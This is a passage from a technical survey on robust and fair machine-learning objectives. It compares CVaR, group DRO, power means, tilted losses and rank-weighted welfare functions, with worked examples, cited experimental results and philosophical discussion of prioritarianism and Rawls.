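Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, found a more basic problem. If the loss is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer, minimising the worst case over a divergence ball gives the same classifier as minimising the average, as long as the worst-case loss is below 1. This is because the adversary can raise the loss only by moving weight from correct answers to errors, and the resulting loss depends only on the number of errors, not on whom they affect.

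For CVaR the relationship is especially simple. *Boosted CVaR Classification* (2021) proves that

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha \;=\; \min\{1,\ \text{average error}/\alpha\}.$$

We can apply this to the four models introduced earlier, with $\alpha$ set to the minority's true share of 10%. Model A has an average error of 4.8% and a CVaR of 48%, and model B has 6.6% and 66%. C and D both reach the maximum CVaR of 100%. Minimising CVaR therefore selects A, as average-loss training does, and A makes errors for 30% of the minority. The bound is correct, since 30% is below 48%, but minimising it has not helped the minority. If every available model had an average error above 10%, CVaR would be 100% for all of them and could not be used to choose between them. *Criterion Collapse and Loss Distribution Control* (2024) also describes this case.

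Choosing at random between two models that make errors for different people, as in the earlier coin toss between models X and Y, can lower the expected loss of the worst-served people without raising the average error.

Developers usually train classifiers on a smooth substitute for the error rate, so the robust and ordinary solutions can differ in practice. Hu and colleagues prove that the benefit of this is limited. With unlimited data and no restriction on the model, the robust objective still has a solution that makes the same predictions as the most accurate classifier for the training distribution. With limited data and a model that outputs a single number, any solution that robust training reaches is also a stationary point of ordinary training with a steeper loss, which gives badly fitted examples more influence. This makes the classifier more sensitive to outliers without necessarily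 making its error rate more robust. The objection is weaker when the training loss is also the loss that matters in use, as in predicting a quantity.

On all eight datasets that Hu and colleagues tested, linear models trained over a Kullback–Leibler ball made more errors than those trained on average loss. Under the worst reweighting of the classes, they had a lower error on only two. Hu and colleagues propose letting the adversary reweight only whole categories that the developer has specified. On a dataset for recognising printed letters, this cut the error under the worst reweighting of the classes from 36.6% to 22.5% but raised the ordinary error from 14.3% to 19.3%. However, their method is close to group DRO, so it requires the labels that the divergence ball was meant to replace.

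### Outliers that look like a minority

A speech recogniser may have a high loss on a recording because the speaker has an unfamiliar accent or because someone typed the wrong transcript. The loss alone does not distinguish the two. Hashimoto and colleagues left open whether any method could both protect unknown groups and resist bad data.

Zhai and colleagues examined the problem on 5,049 training examples from the COMPAS reoffending data. CVaR and chi-square training did worse than average-loss training, and their accuracy fluctuated between passes through the data. The researchers then removed the 200 examples with the highest loss and retrained the model, doing this five times in all. On the remaining 4,049 examples, both robust methods performed well and were stable. When the researchers flipped 20% of the labels at random, average-loss training did only slightly worse, but the robust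 methods did much worse. The label flips are the clearer evidence, because the 1,000 discarded examples may have included people whom the model served badly as well as errors in the data.

Their remedy, DORO, discards a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the examples with the highest losses in each batch and applies the robust objective to the rest. They tested it with overlapping groups, four for COMPAS and 16 for each of the other datasets:

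| Worst-group accuracy | COMPAS | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 68.8% | 53.9% | 64.6% |
| CVaR | 68.2% | 66.4% | 63.9% |
| CVaR with discarding | 69.1% | 72.2% | 68.0% |
| Chi-square | 67.3% | 67.8% | 65.6% |
| Chi-square with discarding | 69.2% | 68.3% | 67.2% |

Discarding helped in every case, though some of the differences are within the margin of error. Without it, CVaR outperformed average-loss training only on CelebA, where it also lowered average accuracy from 95.0% to 82.8%. These results depend on group labels too, because Zhai and colleagues used them to choose the settings and the final model. They tried several ways of choosing without labels and found none satisfactory. With $\varepsilon$ at 1%, the best $\alpha$ on CelebA was about 0.25. The smallest group makes up only 0.8% of the data, so the CVaR bound at that $\alpha$ does not cover it.

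Discarding can also remove the people the objective is meant to protect. If we drop the user with a loss of 1.1 from the ten-user example, the average loss of the worst-served fifth falls from 1.0 to 0.54. This is an improvement if a typing error caused the high loss, but if the user's accent caused it, the objective no longer includes the worst-off user.

The theory offers little reassurance here. Zhai and colleagues limit the worst group's loss to the larger of two terms, one of which is

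$$\frac{3\sigma}{\alpha}\sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}},$$

where $\sigma$ is an upper limit on the root-mean-square loss. With 1% bad data and a smallest group of 10%, this is about $3.0\sigma$. No group of that size can have an average loss above $\sigma/\sqrt{\alpha} \approx 3.2\sigma$ under any model, so the guarantee adds almost nothing.

Data planted by an attacker can also be mistaken for minority examples. Panaitescu-Liess, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Like Oil and Water*, studied two methods that try to identify minority examples and give them more weight. One of them, Just Train Twice, picks the examples that a first model gets wrong. The two methods picked out 93% to 97% of the smallest group, but also 98% to 100% of the planted examples. In the worst case, the extra weight raised an attack's success rate from 0% to over 97%. Filters meant to remove planted data can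 also remove minority examples, which in one experiment lowered the worst group's accuracy from 55% to 41%. Combining the two kinds of method did not solve the problem, because each counteracted the other. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues also prove, under specific assumptions, that loss cannot distinguish planted examples from minority ones.

### Using more than the loss

Some newer methods therefore use how an example would change the model. Li, Yao and colleagues (*Alpha and Prejudice*, 2024) define $\alpha$-sized worst-case fairness as the highest achievable performance for the worst-served $N\alpha$ of $N$ training examples, which is CVaR applied to the training data. They suggest a way to estimate $\alpha$ without recording anyone's group. Each person is asked whether they belong to the group and tosses a coin. On tails they answer truthfully, and on heads a second toss decides the answer.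 If a share $\beta$ of people report belonging to the group, its true share is about $2\beta - \tfrac12$. A reported share of 30% implies a true share of about 10%, but no single answer reveals whether that person is a member.

Their training method computes the direction in which the parameters should move to help the worst-served examples as a whole. It weights each example by how closely its gradient agrees with that direction, and gives no weight to examples whose gradients oppose it. So an odd example with a high loss may count for little, and a well-served example can still count if learning from it helps the worst-served.

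On the Adult income data, worst-group accuracy was 69.7% with chi-square training, 69.9% with CVaR and 79.8% with the new method. The minimax Pareto method, which uses the true group labels, reached 81.2%. On COMPAS, chi-square training and CVaR both did worse than chance, at 47.7% and 48.8%, while the new method reached 64.6%. Li and colleagues set $\alpha$ to the smallest group's actual share, which was below 10% on every dataset, whereas Zhai and colleagues had tuned it. The theory calls for using the actual share, but this can work poorly in practice because training then uses very few examples at a time. A variant of the new method also removes examples whose gradients are unlike any others, but this could remove members of a very small minority.

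Recent theory has made more progress on corrupted data than on unlabelled groups. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas, 2025) gives an efficient algorithm whose guaranteed error grows like $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the corrupted share of the data, so cutting that share from 4% to 1% halves the guaranteed error. The result covers certain models with convex losses and a Wasserstein ball, which limits how far data points can move. The size of such a ball has no direct connection to the smallest group's share, and the result does not extend to CVaR or chi-square balls. *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2026) addresses CVaR. Its estimator truncates extreme losses, averages the data in blocks and takes the median of the averages, so a few corrupted blocks have little effect.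 The guarantees are statistical and mostly do not address how to compute the estimator efficiently. *Distributionally Robust Survival Models under Subpopulation Shift and Outlier Contamination* (2026) considers corrupted data in models of how long patients survive, where hidden groups and outliers can occur together.

Another approach is to learn the groups from patterns in the data. *Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm* (2025) trains one model to sort people into groups and a separate classifier for each group. The goal is that no group would do better with a shared classifier or with another group's classifier. However, the learned groups may not match any that people would recognise as disadvantaged.

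The most direct way to tell a mislabelled example from a neglected one is to compare it with examples that someone has checked. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) uses a small set with group labels to estimate how each training example affects the worst group, and gives almost no weight to mislabelled minority examples. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* builds a reference set from labelled validation data, with most of the weight on minorities, and gives more weight to training examples that resemble reference examples with the same answer. A waterbird on land wrongly labelled as a landbird has few close matches among the reference landbirds, so it gets a low weight however high its loss. The method still worked when the errors were concentrated in minority groups, where an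 earlier technique for correcting labels failed. Both methods work with far fewer group labels than group DRO, but they can only protect groups that someone has already identified.

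## Objectives between the average and the worst case

Group DRO gives weight only to the worst-served group, and CVaR only to the worst-served fraction of people. Several families of objectives instead count everyone but give more weight to the worse off, as the Priority View does. Each has parameters that move it from the average to the worst case, and its intermediate settings are closer to prioritarianism than maximin is.

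### Power means

The power mean of the group losses is

$$M_\rho(L) \;=\; \Big(\sum_g p_g\,L_g^{\,\rho}\Big)^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho \ge 1,$$

where $p_g$ is again a group's population share. At $\rho = 1$ this is the average loss, and as $\rho$ grows it approaches the highest group loss. The outer root only returns the score to the scale of the losses, so $\rho = 2$ ranks models exactly as the squared errors did earlier.

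For utilities, where higher is better, the exponent runs downwards from 1. It gives the mean at 1, the geometric mean (known as Nash welfare) at 0 and the minimum at $-\infty$. *Optimal Voting* (2026) uses this version to judge voting rules. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *FairDICE*, use an equivalent form called α-fairness, which maximises the sum of

$$u_\alpha(x) = \frac{x^{1-\alpha}}{1-\alpha} \;\;(\alpha \neq 1), \qquad u_1(x) = \log x.$$

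Here $\alpha$ is $1-\rho$ and is unrelated to the level of CVaR. The sum of utilities corresponds to $\alpha = 0$, Nash welfare to $\alpha = 1$, and maximin to the limit as $\alpha$ grows. A small gain to someone at level $x$ counts in proportion to $x^{-\alpha}$, so at $\alpha = 2$ it counts four times as much as the same gain to someone twice as well off.

The family is popular partly because it follows from a few plausible requirements. Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance*, list four: a welfare function should prefer an outcome that is better for everyone, ignore who holds which position, ignore people whose benefits do not change, and keep its ranking when all benefits are multiplied by the same number. Any continuous function that meets these requirements ranks outcomes by a sum of powers or logarithms of people's benefits.

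For the four models introduced earlier, the power means of group error (in per cent) are:

| Exponent | A | B | C | D | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.80 | 6.60 | 12 | 11.05 | A |
| 1.42 | 6.71 | 6.69 | 12 | 11.05 | B |
| 2 | 9.67 | 6.84 | 12 | 11.05 | B |
| 5 | 18.93 | 7.96 | 12 | 11.05 | B |
| 30 | 27.78 | 11.11 | 12 | 11.09 | D |
| ∞ | 30 | 12 | 12 | 11.5 | D |

B overtakes A at an exponent of about 1.42. D overtakes B only at about 29.2, because D gives the majority an error of 11%, almost as high as the minority's. A half-point drop in the minority's error can outweigh a five-point rise in the majority's only if the function rises extremely steeply between 11% and 12%. At an exponent of 30, a small cut in error for someone at 12% counts about 537 million times as much as the same cut for someone at 6%, a ratio few prioritarians would accept.

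The thresholds also depend on the group weights. If both groups count equally whatever their size, B is already the best choice at an exponent of 1, and D overtakes it at about 11.2.

The formula's result also depends on averaging within groups before comparing them. If the formula used each person's own result, scored 0 or 1, only the total number of errors would matter, as with the divergence balls that Hu and colleagues studied, and the developer would again choose A.

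### Tilted losses

The tilted loss, or log-sum-exp loss, replaces the power with an exponential:

$$R_t(L) \;=\; \frac{1}{t}\,\log \sum_g p_g\,e^{\,t L_g}.$$

*On Tilted Losses in Machine Learning* (Li, Beirami and colleagues, 2021) shows that the tilted loss approaches the average loss as $t$ goes to 0 and the maximum as $t$ goes to infinity. In gradient descent, each group's gradient is weighted in proportion to $p_g e^{tL_g}$. Unlike group DRO's weights, which build up over past rounds, these depend only on the current losses, so a fixed $t$ limits how far they can concentrate on the worst group. The tilted loss is also smooth, which makes it easier to optimise than a maximum. In the paper's experiments, training with it took at most two to three times as long as training on the average loss.

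With errors written as fractions, B overtakes A at a tilt of about 4. The tilt can also be negative. *Generalization In Multi-Objective Machine Learning* (2022) describes positive values as encouraging fairness between groups and negative values as protecting the model against outlier groups, so a developer who uses a negative value treats a badly served group as noise.

### Rank weights

Generalised Gini functions sort the losses from highest to lowest, $L_{(1)} \ge L_{(2)} \ge \dots \ge L_{(m)}$, and give each *position* a fixed weight:

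$$G_k(L) \;=\; \sum_{i=1}^m k_i\,L_{(i)}, \qquad k_1 \ge k_2 \ge \dots \ge k_m \ge 0, \quad \sum_i k_i = 1.$$

Equal weights give the average across positions, and a weight of 1 on the first position gives the maximum. In the four-model example the minority is never better served than the majority, so the choice depends only on the weight given to the worse-served group. A is best if that weight is below 18.2%, B is best from there to 90.9%, and D is best above that.

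CVaR is a boundary case of this family. At a level of 20% with ten users, it gives each of the two worst-served users half the weight and everyone else none. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Li and Cao, 2026) requires weights that are positive and strictly decreasing. With positive weights, a gain to anyone counts, and with decreasing weights, shifting benefit from a better-off to a worse-off person is an improvement. CVaR guarantees neither property, because it does not count gains outside the worst-served fraction and does not change when benefit is transferred within it.

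*Superquantiles at Work* (2022) applies CVaR to a list of group losses, where it has the same gaps. *Fairness in multi-class multi-group classification problems via contextial coherent risk measures* (2026) includes objectives that mix CVaR with the mean. In the ten-user case, an equal mix gives every user some weight, with 0.30 for each of the two worst-served users and 0.05 for each of the others.

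### A person's own level or their rank

Power means and tilted losses are prioritarian in form. They add up a transformed loss for each group, and the relative weight of two groups depends only on their own losses and sizes. Under rank weights, the relative weight can also depend on a third group's loss.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025) illustrates the difference between rank-weighted and prioritarian views with three people. A change would raise Able's well-being from 50 to 54, lower Baker's from 100 to 90, and leave Rick's the same. With rank weights of 3, 2 and 1 from worst off to best off, the change improves the outcome if Rick is at 70 (the score rises from 390 to 392) but worsens it if Rick is at 10 (the score falls from 230 to 228). When Rick is at 10, Able is no longer the worst off, so Able's gain has a weight of 2 instead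 of 3. A prioritarian gives the same verdict in both cases.

Philosophers use the term "separability" for the requirement that unaffected people make no difference to a decision. Parfit defended a version of it by remarking that research in Egyptology cannot be relevant to a decision about having children today. Separability also has a practical advantage, because someone who accepts it can ignore everyone a decision will not affect. A developer who uses rank weights cannot, because adding an accent group to an audit could reverse the choice between two speech recognisers, even if both had the same error rate for the new group.

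CVaR violates separability especially abruptly. In the ten-user example, the user with a loss of 0.9 has half the weight at a level of 20%. If a well-served user's loss rises to 2.0, the user at 0.9 drops out of the worst-served fifth and their weight falls to zero, even though their own loss has not changed.

Some philosophers still defend rank weights. In *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, Buchak (2017) calls her position relative prioritarianism. It holds that inequality is not bad in itself, but that people who are worse off than others have a stronger claim to benefits. She imagines someone choosing a society in which they have an equal chance of being any member. Suppose one policy puts 20% of people at a utility of 1, 50% at 4, 29% at 6 and 1% at 7, while another puts everyone at 4. The first has the higher average, 4.01. But a cautious chooser may give less than proportional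 weight to benefits that only some people get. If the chooser squares the share of people who receive each further benefit, the first policy scores 3.10 and the second still scores 4, so the second is better.

Reasonable people differ in how cautious they are, but Buchak needs a single attitude to risk for everyone. She argues that someone who decides for others without knowing their attitudes to risk should adopt the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable. For example, if an acquaintance has a sore shoulder and heat might either cure it or cause intense pain, one should offer ice.

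Liang and Lu (2024), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Social Welfare*, start from the same thought experiment but arrive at a sum of transformed utilities, because their chooser maximises the expected value of a concave function of utility. In the version for groups, the chooser is averse to the risk of belonging to a badly treated group but may be neutral about risk within it, as in $\sum_g p_g\varphi(L_g)$. Whether the veil of ignorance supports caring about level or rank therefore depends on which theory of rational risk-taking is right. Nebel (2020), in *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance*, objects that Buchak's method, extended to uncertain prospects, recommends some choices that go against everyone's rational preferences and others that guarantee a worse distribution.

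### Concern for the worse off, or caution about the weights

Cousins proves that a utilitarian who is unsure about the group weights can arrive at the Gini formula. Suppose the developer knows that three groups make up 60%, 30% and 10% of future users, but not which group has which share. If the groups' losses are 20, 10 and 5, the average loss could be anywhere from 8 to 15.5, depending on how the shares match up with the groups. The worst match gives the largest share to the group with the highest loss, the next largest to the next, and so on:

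$$0.6 \times 20 + 0.3 \times 10 + 0.1 \times 5 = 15.5.$$

This is $G_k$ with weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Someone who minimises it may hold that the worst-off group's claims deserve 60% of the weight, or may weigh everyone's claims equally and want to guard against the least favourable match. Cousins notes that the same formula follows from fairness axioms that do not involve robustness.

A related result covers a developer who knows the current group shares but allows for some change in those shares. If each group's future share is at least $\gamma$ times its current one, the highest possible average loss is $\gamma$ times the current average plus $1-\gamma$ times the worst group's loss. In the four-model example, B becomes a better choice than A once more than 9.1% of the future user base could come from any group. For D, the threshold is 89.9%.

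The tilted loss can be read as priority for the worse off, caution about the weights, or a dislike of inequality. Li, Beirami and colleagues show that it equals the highest value of the reweighted average loss minus a penalty for moving the weights away from the data. They also show that it equals the ordinary average loss plus a term that measures how unequal the losses are. For model A at a tilt of 4, the tilted loss is 6.69%. The maximum comes from giving the minority 25% of the weight, which raises A's average loss to 9.11% and incurs a penalty of 2.42 points. The same 6.69% is A's ordinary average of 4.80% plus 1.89 points for inequality.

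The third reading is possible quite generally because, according to a theorem cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, any prioritarian ranking can also be written as total well-being minus some measure of inequality. Parfit distinguishes prioritarians from egalitarians by their reasons, which cannot be inferred from the ranking alone.

Power means fit the robustness interpretation less well, because Cousins derives them by changing what the planner cares about as well as limiting the adversary's choice of weights. He also combines power means and rank weights into one family, but knows of no set of axioms that characterises it. Imposing the axioms for power means and those for rank weights together leaves only the average and the worst case.

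A training objective is therefore weak evidence of its designer's moral principle. A better test is what the designer would do if the facts changed. Suppose a developer chose B and then learned for certain that future users would be 90% majority and 10% minority. If the developer chose B out of caution about the user mix, that reason no longer applies, and the developer should return to A. A prioritarian would keep B, because the minority is still worse off under A.

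### Choosing the priority parameter

An exponent or tilt can be interpreted only relative to the scale of the losses. Suppose the developer applies power means to accuracy instead of error, so that A scores 98% for the majority and 70% for the minority. Nash welfare then selects A. B ranks first only when the exponent falls below about −2.4, and D only below about −224. The models are the same, but zero now represents complete failure instead of perfect service, which changes the ratios between groups.

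*Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?* (2024) sets out which members of the power-mean family make sense for each kind of comparison between people. If only the sizes of gains and losses are comparable, only the sum makes sense. If only levels are comparable, only the minimum and maximum do. The exponents in between require a scale with a meaningful zero, on which one person can be twice as well off as another. Error rates probably do not measure well-being on such a scale.

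Adding the same amount to every loss does not affect a tilted loss's ranking, but changing the units can unless the tilt is rescaled. A tilt of 4 for errors written as fractions is equivalent to a tilt of 0.04 for errors in percentage points. Rank weights give the same ranking after either change. This practical advantage may make them easier to justify, even for a developer who prefers prioritarianism in principle.

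One way to choose an exponent is to judge how much cuts in error should count for people at different error levels. If a small cut for someone at 12% should count four times as much as an equal cut for someone at 6%, then $2^{\rho-1} = 4$ and $\rho = 3$. A second comparison, between people at 30% and 10%, can test this choice, since the same exponent implies a ratio of nine. If that ratio seems too high or too low, a power mean may be the wrong functional form.

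Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Social Welfare Functions*, propose inferring the exponent from a policymaker's past decisions, such as those of health officials during the Covid-19 pandemic. The number of comparisons needed grows with the logarithm of the number of people if each person's weight is known, and slightly faster than linearly if the weights must be learned too. The method can tolerate some mistaken choices, but it recovers the priorities that officials acted on, which may not be the ones they should have had. It also needs choices that narrow down the exponent. Someone who picks B from the four models, for example, could have any exponent between 1.42 and 29.2.

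Developers sometimes try several values of the parameter and keep the one with the best results, which risks choosing a value that fits chance features of the data. A result in *Generalization In Multi-Objective Machine Learning* offers some protection against this for tilted losses. If a bound on the difference between training and population loss holds for each group, a similar bound holds for every tilt at once, including one chosen after training.

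Developers can also put off choosing an exponent. In *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*, Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025) point out that small changes in the exponent can lead to very different decisions, so they compute a small portfolio of options that contains a nearly optimal one for every exponent from $-\infty$ to 1. One of their tests used data from an Indian health programme that must decide which mothers a health worker should call. Among the decision rules already trained, a single rule achieved at least 92.4% of the best possible welfare at every exponent, and the better of two rules achieved at least 98.2%. No portfolio in their tests needed more than ten options.

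Of the four models, either A, B or D is the best choice at any exponent from 1 upwards. A developer who can say only that the right exponent lies between 2 and 10 can choose B.

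## Who counts as the worst-off group

Group DRO, minimax fairness and power means all compare groups that someone has already defined. Dividing the same people differently can change which group is worst off and which model is best. In this invented example, a speech recogniser has 400 users, 100 in each combination of age and accent.

| Error rate | Model J | Model K | Model L |
|---|---|---|---|
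| Young, local accent | 4% | 4% | 15% |
| Young, regional accent | 8% | 24% | 16% |
| Older, local accent | 22% | 8% | 17% |
| Older, regional accent | 20% | 22% | 18% |
| Worst group by accent | 14% (regional) | 23% (regional) | 17% (regional) |
| Worst group by age | 21% (older) | 15% (older) | 17.5% (older) |
| Worst group by both | 22% (older, local) | 24% (young, regional) | 18% (older, regional) |

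A developer who applies maximin chooses J if users are grouped by accent, K if they are grouped by age, and L if they are grouped by both. Regional speakers are the worst-off accent group under J, but J serves older users with a local accent worst of all. These users belong to the better-served accent group, whose average of 13% combines their 22% with the 4% of young local speakers.

Finer groups give stronger protection, because a coarse group's error cannot exceed that of its worst subgroup. L's limit of 18% therefore also holds for each age and each accent. This protection comes with a higher average error (16.5%, against 13.5% for J).

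### Fairness gerrymandering

Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, imagine an extreme case in which a population is divided evenly and independently by race (black or white) and gender. A classifier gives a favourable result to every black man and white woman, and to no black women or white men. Each race and each gender gets a favourable result half the time, so auditing either attribute alone would not reveal the disparity.

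Ordinary training can produce milder versions of this without anyone intending it. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) reports that common fairness methods often satisfy a constraint for each attribute separately while substantially violating it for combinations of attributes.

Checking every combination quickly becomes a large task. Ten attributes with two values each give 1,024 full combinations, and 59,049 groups if a group may leave some attributes open, as "older women" does. Nor can a developer protect every conceivable group. The people whom a classifier gets wrong are also a group, and their error rate is 100% under any imperfect classifier. Kearns and colleagues therefore consider only groups that a fairly simple rule can pick out from protected attributes. For each such group $g$ they require

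$$\alpha_g\,\beta_g \le \gamma,$$

where $\alpha_g$ is the group's share of the population, $\beta_g$ is the gap between its rate of favourable results and the overall rate, and $\gamma$ is a limit that the developer chooses. With $\gamma = 0.01$, a group that makes up a quarter of the population can have a gap of at most 4 points, but a group that makes up 1% can have any gap at all. Maximin makes no such allowance for size.

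Because of this weighting, the number of examples needed to check all the groups grows only with the number of attributes. But Kearns and colleagues prove that finding a violation is computationally as hard as a standard learning problem, finding a rule that predicts noisy labels slightly better than a trivial guess. No known efficient method always solves this problem, even for simple rules, but ordinary learning algorithms often do well on real data and can serve as auditors. In training, an auditor searches for the group with the largest violation and the learner then adds a penalty for it, much as the adversary in group DRO shifts weight between groups.

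They tested this on the Communities and Crime data, with the task of predicting which communities were in the top 30% for violent crime. The auditor could define groups by any weighted combination of 18 attributes, most of them racial statistics. The available models ranged from one with 12% error and a violation of 0.025 to one with 21% error and no violation that the auditor could find. These violations concern false positives, so $\alpha_g$ is the share of all communities that are in the group and have low crime. If that share is 10%, a violation of 0.025 means a gap of 25 percentage points in the false positive rate. All the results are for the training data.

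### Measuring small groups

A small group's error rate is harder to estimate. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) notes that the expected squared error of the estimate is typically inversely proportional to the group's size. In its diabetes data, almost half of the intersectional groups have fewer than 25 people. If a group's true error rate is 20%, the standard error of the estimate is 8 percentage points with 25 people and 0.8 with 2,500.

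When groups are small, the group with the highest measured error rate may rank worst only by chance. Suppose 100 groups have 25 people each, and every group has a true error rate of 20%. The highest measured rate will typically be about 40%, and a developer who gives that group priority is responding to noise.

*meval* (2025), a toolbox for performance analysis, lets users set a minimum group size and a maximum number of attributes to combine, and attaches a confidence interval to every result. This is sensible practice, but it means that a group below the minimum size can never count as the worst-off, however poorly the model performs on it.

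*Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (2024) describes a method that does not require a list of groups. The developer picks some characteristics, such as age and race, estimates the expected loss for people with each combination of those characteristics, and averages these losses over the worst-served fraction of people. This is CVaR applied to expected losses instead of individual ones, so it does not single out people who were merely unlucky. The developer can also look for the smallest fraction whose average loss is acceptable. For model J, if 21% is the highest acceptable error, that fraction is one half. The developer must still choose the characteristics, and the choice matters. In the paper's data, performance varied significantly once age and race were considered together instead of separately.

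### Training with incomplete group labels

Often a developer knows the groups but has group labels for only some of the training examples. *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (Lokhande, Sohn and colleagues, 2022) proposes training against the assignment of unlabelled examples to groups that makes the worst group's loss highest. The assignment must match the known labels and keep each group close to its known or estimated share of the data. If the true assignment meets these constraints, the resulting loss is at least as high as the true worst-group loss, so training reduces an upper bound on the true worst-group loss.

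The earlier example of ten users, eight with a loss of 0.1 and the others with 0.9 and 1.1, shows how labels help. Suppose a fifth of the users belong to a minority. With no labels, the adversary puts the two worst-served users in the minority, which gives it a loss of 1.0, the same as CVaR at 20%. If a single label shows that the user with a loss of 1.1 belongs to the majority, the highest possible minority loss falls to 0.5. When every label is known, the method becomes ordinary group DRO.

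Lokhande and colleagues labelled about 10% of the training examples in four datasets and measured accuracy on the minority group:

| Training | Waterbirds | Coloured digits | Adult income | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 60% | 13% | 68% | 45% |
| Robust training without group labels | 65% | 10% | 68% | 39% |
| Group DRO on the labelled tenth only | 44% | 36% | 67% | 40% |
| Worst-case assignment | 65% | 39% | 71% | 49% |
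| Group DRO with all labels | 83% | 50% | 82% | 80% |

Worst-case assignment was the best or joint best of the methods without full labels, but usually by a small margin, and on CelebA it closed little of the gap to training with full labels. The labelled part of Waterbirds contained only five waterbirds on land. The method estimates the groups' shares from the labelled examples, which works if labels are missing at random but may not if, for instance, members of a minority are more reluctant to state their ethnicity. Allowing more deviation from the estimated shares guards against this but loosens the limit.

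A less cautious approach is to predict the missing labels. Ghosal and Li (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Probabilistic Group*, train a classifier on the labelled examples to estimate the probability $\pi_{ig}$ that example $i$ belongs to group $g$. The group's loss is then

$$L_g = \frac{\sum_i \pi_{ig}\,\ell_i}{\sum_i \pi_{ig}},$$

to which they add Sagawa and colleagues' adjustment for group size. A photograph of a waterbird on a shoreline might count 60% towards waterbirds on land and 40% towards waterbirds on water.

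They compared this with several methods that don't need group labels in the training data. Just Train Twice gives more weight to examples that a first model gets wrong. EIIL infers groups from a first model's behaviour, and SSA also predicts the missing labels. All the methods in the table use group labels from the validation set, and group DRO also uses those from the training set.

| Worst-group accuracy | Waterbirds | CelebA |
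|---|---|---|
| CVaR | 75.9% | 64.4% |
| EIIL | 78.7% | 83.3% |
| Just Train Twice | 86.7% | 81.1% |
| SSA | 89.0% | 89.8% |
| Probabilistic groups | 91.0% | 90.0% |
| Group DRO | 90.7% | 88.7% |

Probabilistic groups did about as well as complete labels, with differences from group DRO no larger than the variation between runs. The method reached 89.4% on CelebA with 988 labelled images, while Lokhande and colleagues reached 49% with 8,030. They selected models mainly by overall accuracy, which explains some of the gap. But group DRO with all labels reached 80% in the same setting, so most of the gap probably comes from their decision not to predict labels.

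They had ethical reasons for that decision. A wrong prediction about a person's group misdescribes them, and a correct one may expose something they chose to withhold. These concerns don't apply to the background of a bird photograph. Prediction also requires data that lets a classifier distinguish the groups. A classifier can easily tell water from land, but perhaps not the ethnicity of loan applicants.

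### Privacy

Even with complete labels, giving extra weight to a small group can conflict with protecting its members' privacy. Differential privacy guarantees that replacing one person's data would change the probability of any training result only slightly. Developers usually achieve it by capping the size of each example's gradient and adding random noise.

Cairney-Leeming and colleagues point out that the cap on gradient size can cancel the group weights. If the cap is 1 and a minority example has a gradient of size 1 and a weight of 21, the cap cuts the weighted gradient from 21 back to 1, as if the example had no extra weight. Their method instead draws more examples from the groups with high weights. Sampling a group more often reveals more about the people in it, so the method also adjusts each group's cap to keep the privacy guarantee the same for everyone.

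| Worst-group accuracy | Digits with one rare class | CelebA | Bank fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary private training | 20.4% | 16.7% | 0.9% |
| Private training with group weights | 62.8% | 28.3% | 44.9% |
| Adaptive sampling and caps | 75.2% | 64.4% | 46.3% |

The method also had the highest average accuracy across groups on all three datasets. The bank-fraud result is below the 50% expected from random guessing, but with ordinary private training the model labelled almost every case as legitimate.

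Privacy protection limits how much a very small group can influence the model in total, whatever method the developer uses. The privacy guarantee in these experiments covers a person's features and correct answer but not their group membership, which may be what they want to keep private.

### Rawls's least advantaged

Rawls identifies the least advantaged by their expected share of primary goods, whereas machine-learning researchers usually define groups by protected attributes, or by combinations of attributes and correct labels. A speech recogniser's worst-served group may therefore include a rich person with a regional accent and exclude a poor person with a local one. Silva (2025), in *Justice and AI Fairness*, criticises researchers for applying the difference principle to groups defined by race or gender, since Rawls meant it for income groups.

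Silva also makes the stronger claim that Rawls's theory is the wrong tool for racist or sexist outputs, because it concerns the basic structure of a society and sets aside the power relations between social groups. He prefers the work of Iris Marion Young, who gives weight to settings in which people with shared experiences can name how others treat them. This matters for choosing groups even if a developer keeps maximin as the objective, because the developer can list only groups that somebody has recognised, and the people affected may recognise a disadvantage that the developer has overlooked.

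Defining the worst-off by the model's errors creates a different problem. In an insurance scheme where everyone pays a premium of 50 to cover a possible loss of 1,000, someone whose valid claim is wrongly refused loses 1,050, compared with 1,000 without insurance. If the wrongly refused are the worst-off group, maximin rejects every scheme that ever makes this mistake, even though all the customers would rather be insured. Judging people by their prospects when they buy the policy avoids this result.

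The data may also leave out people who have a stake in the outcome. A dataset for predicting reoffending contains defendants, but the predictions also affect potential victims and the taxpayers who pay for prisons. Neither group can be the worst-off group in an analysis that includes only defendants.

### How wide the group should be

Group DRO is utilitarian within groups because it averages the loss in each one, and Rawls also wanted some averaging among the least advantaged. Tungodden and Vallentyne (2006), in *Who are the least advantaged?*, point out that most people read his principle as leximin over individuals, although he wrote that the least advantaged are not literally the single worst-off person. They then ask which definitions of the group allow trade-offs among its members.

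Suppose the least advantaged are everyone below the average. An outcome is more just if somebody in this group gains and nobody in it loses, counting anyone who is below the average in either of the two outcomes. The following invented outcomes show each person's level of benefit:

| Outcome | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Person 4 | Average | Below average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 3 | 3 | 10 | 4.25 | 1, 2 and 3 |
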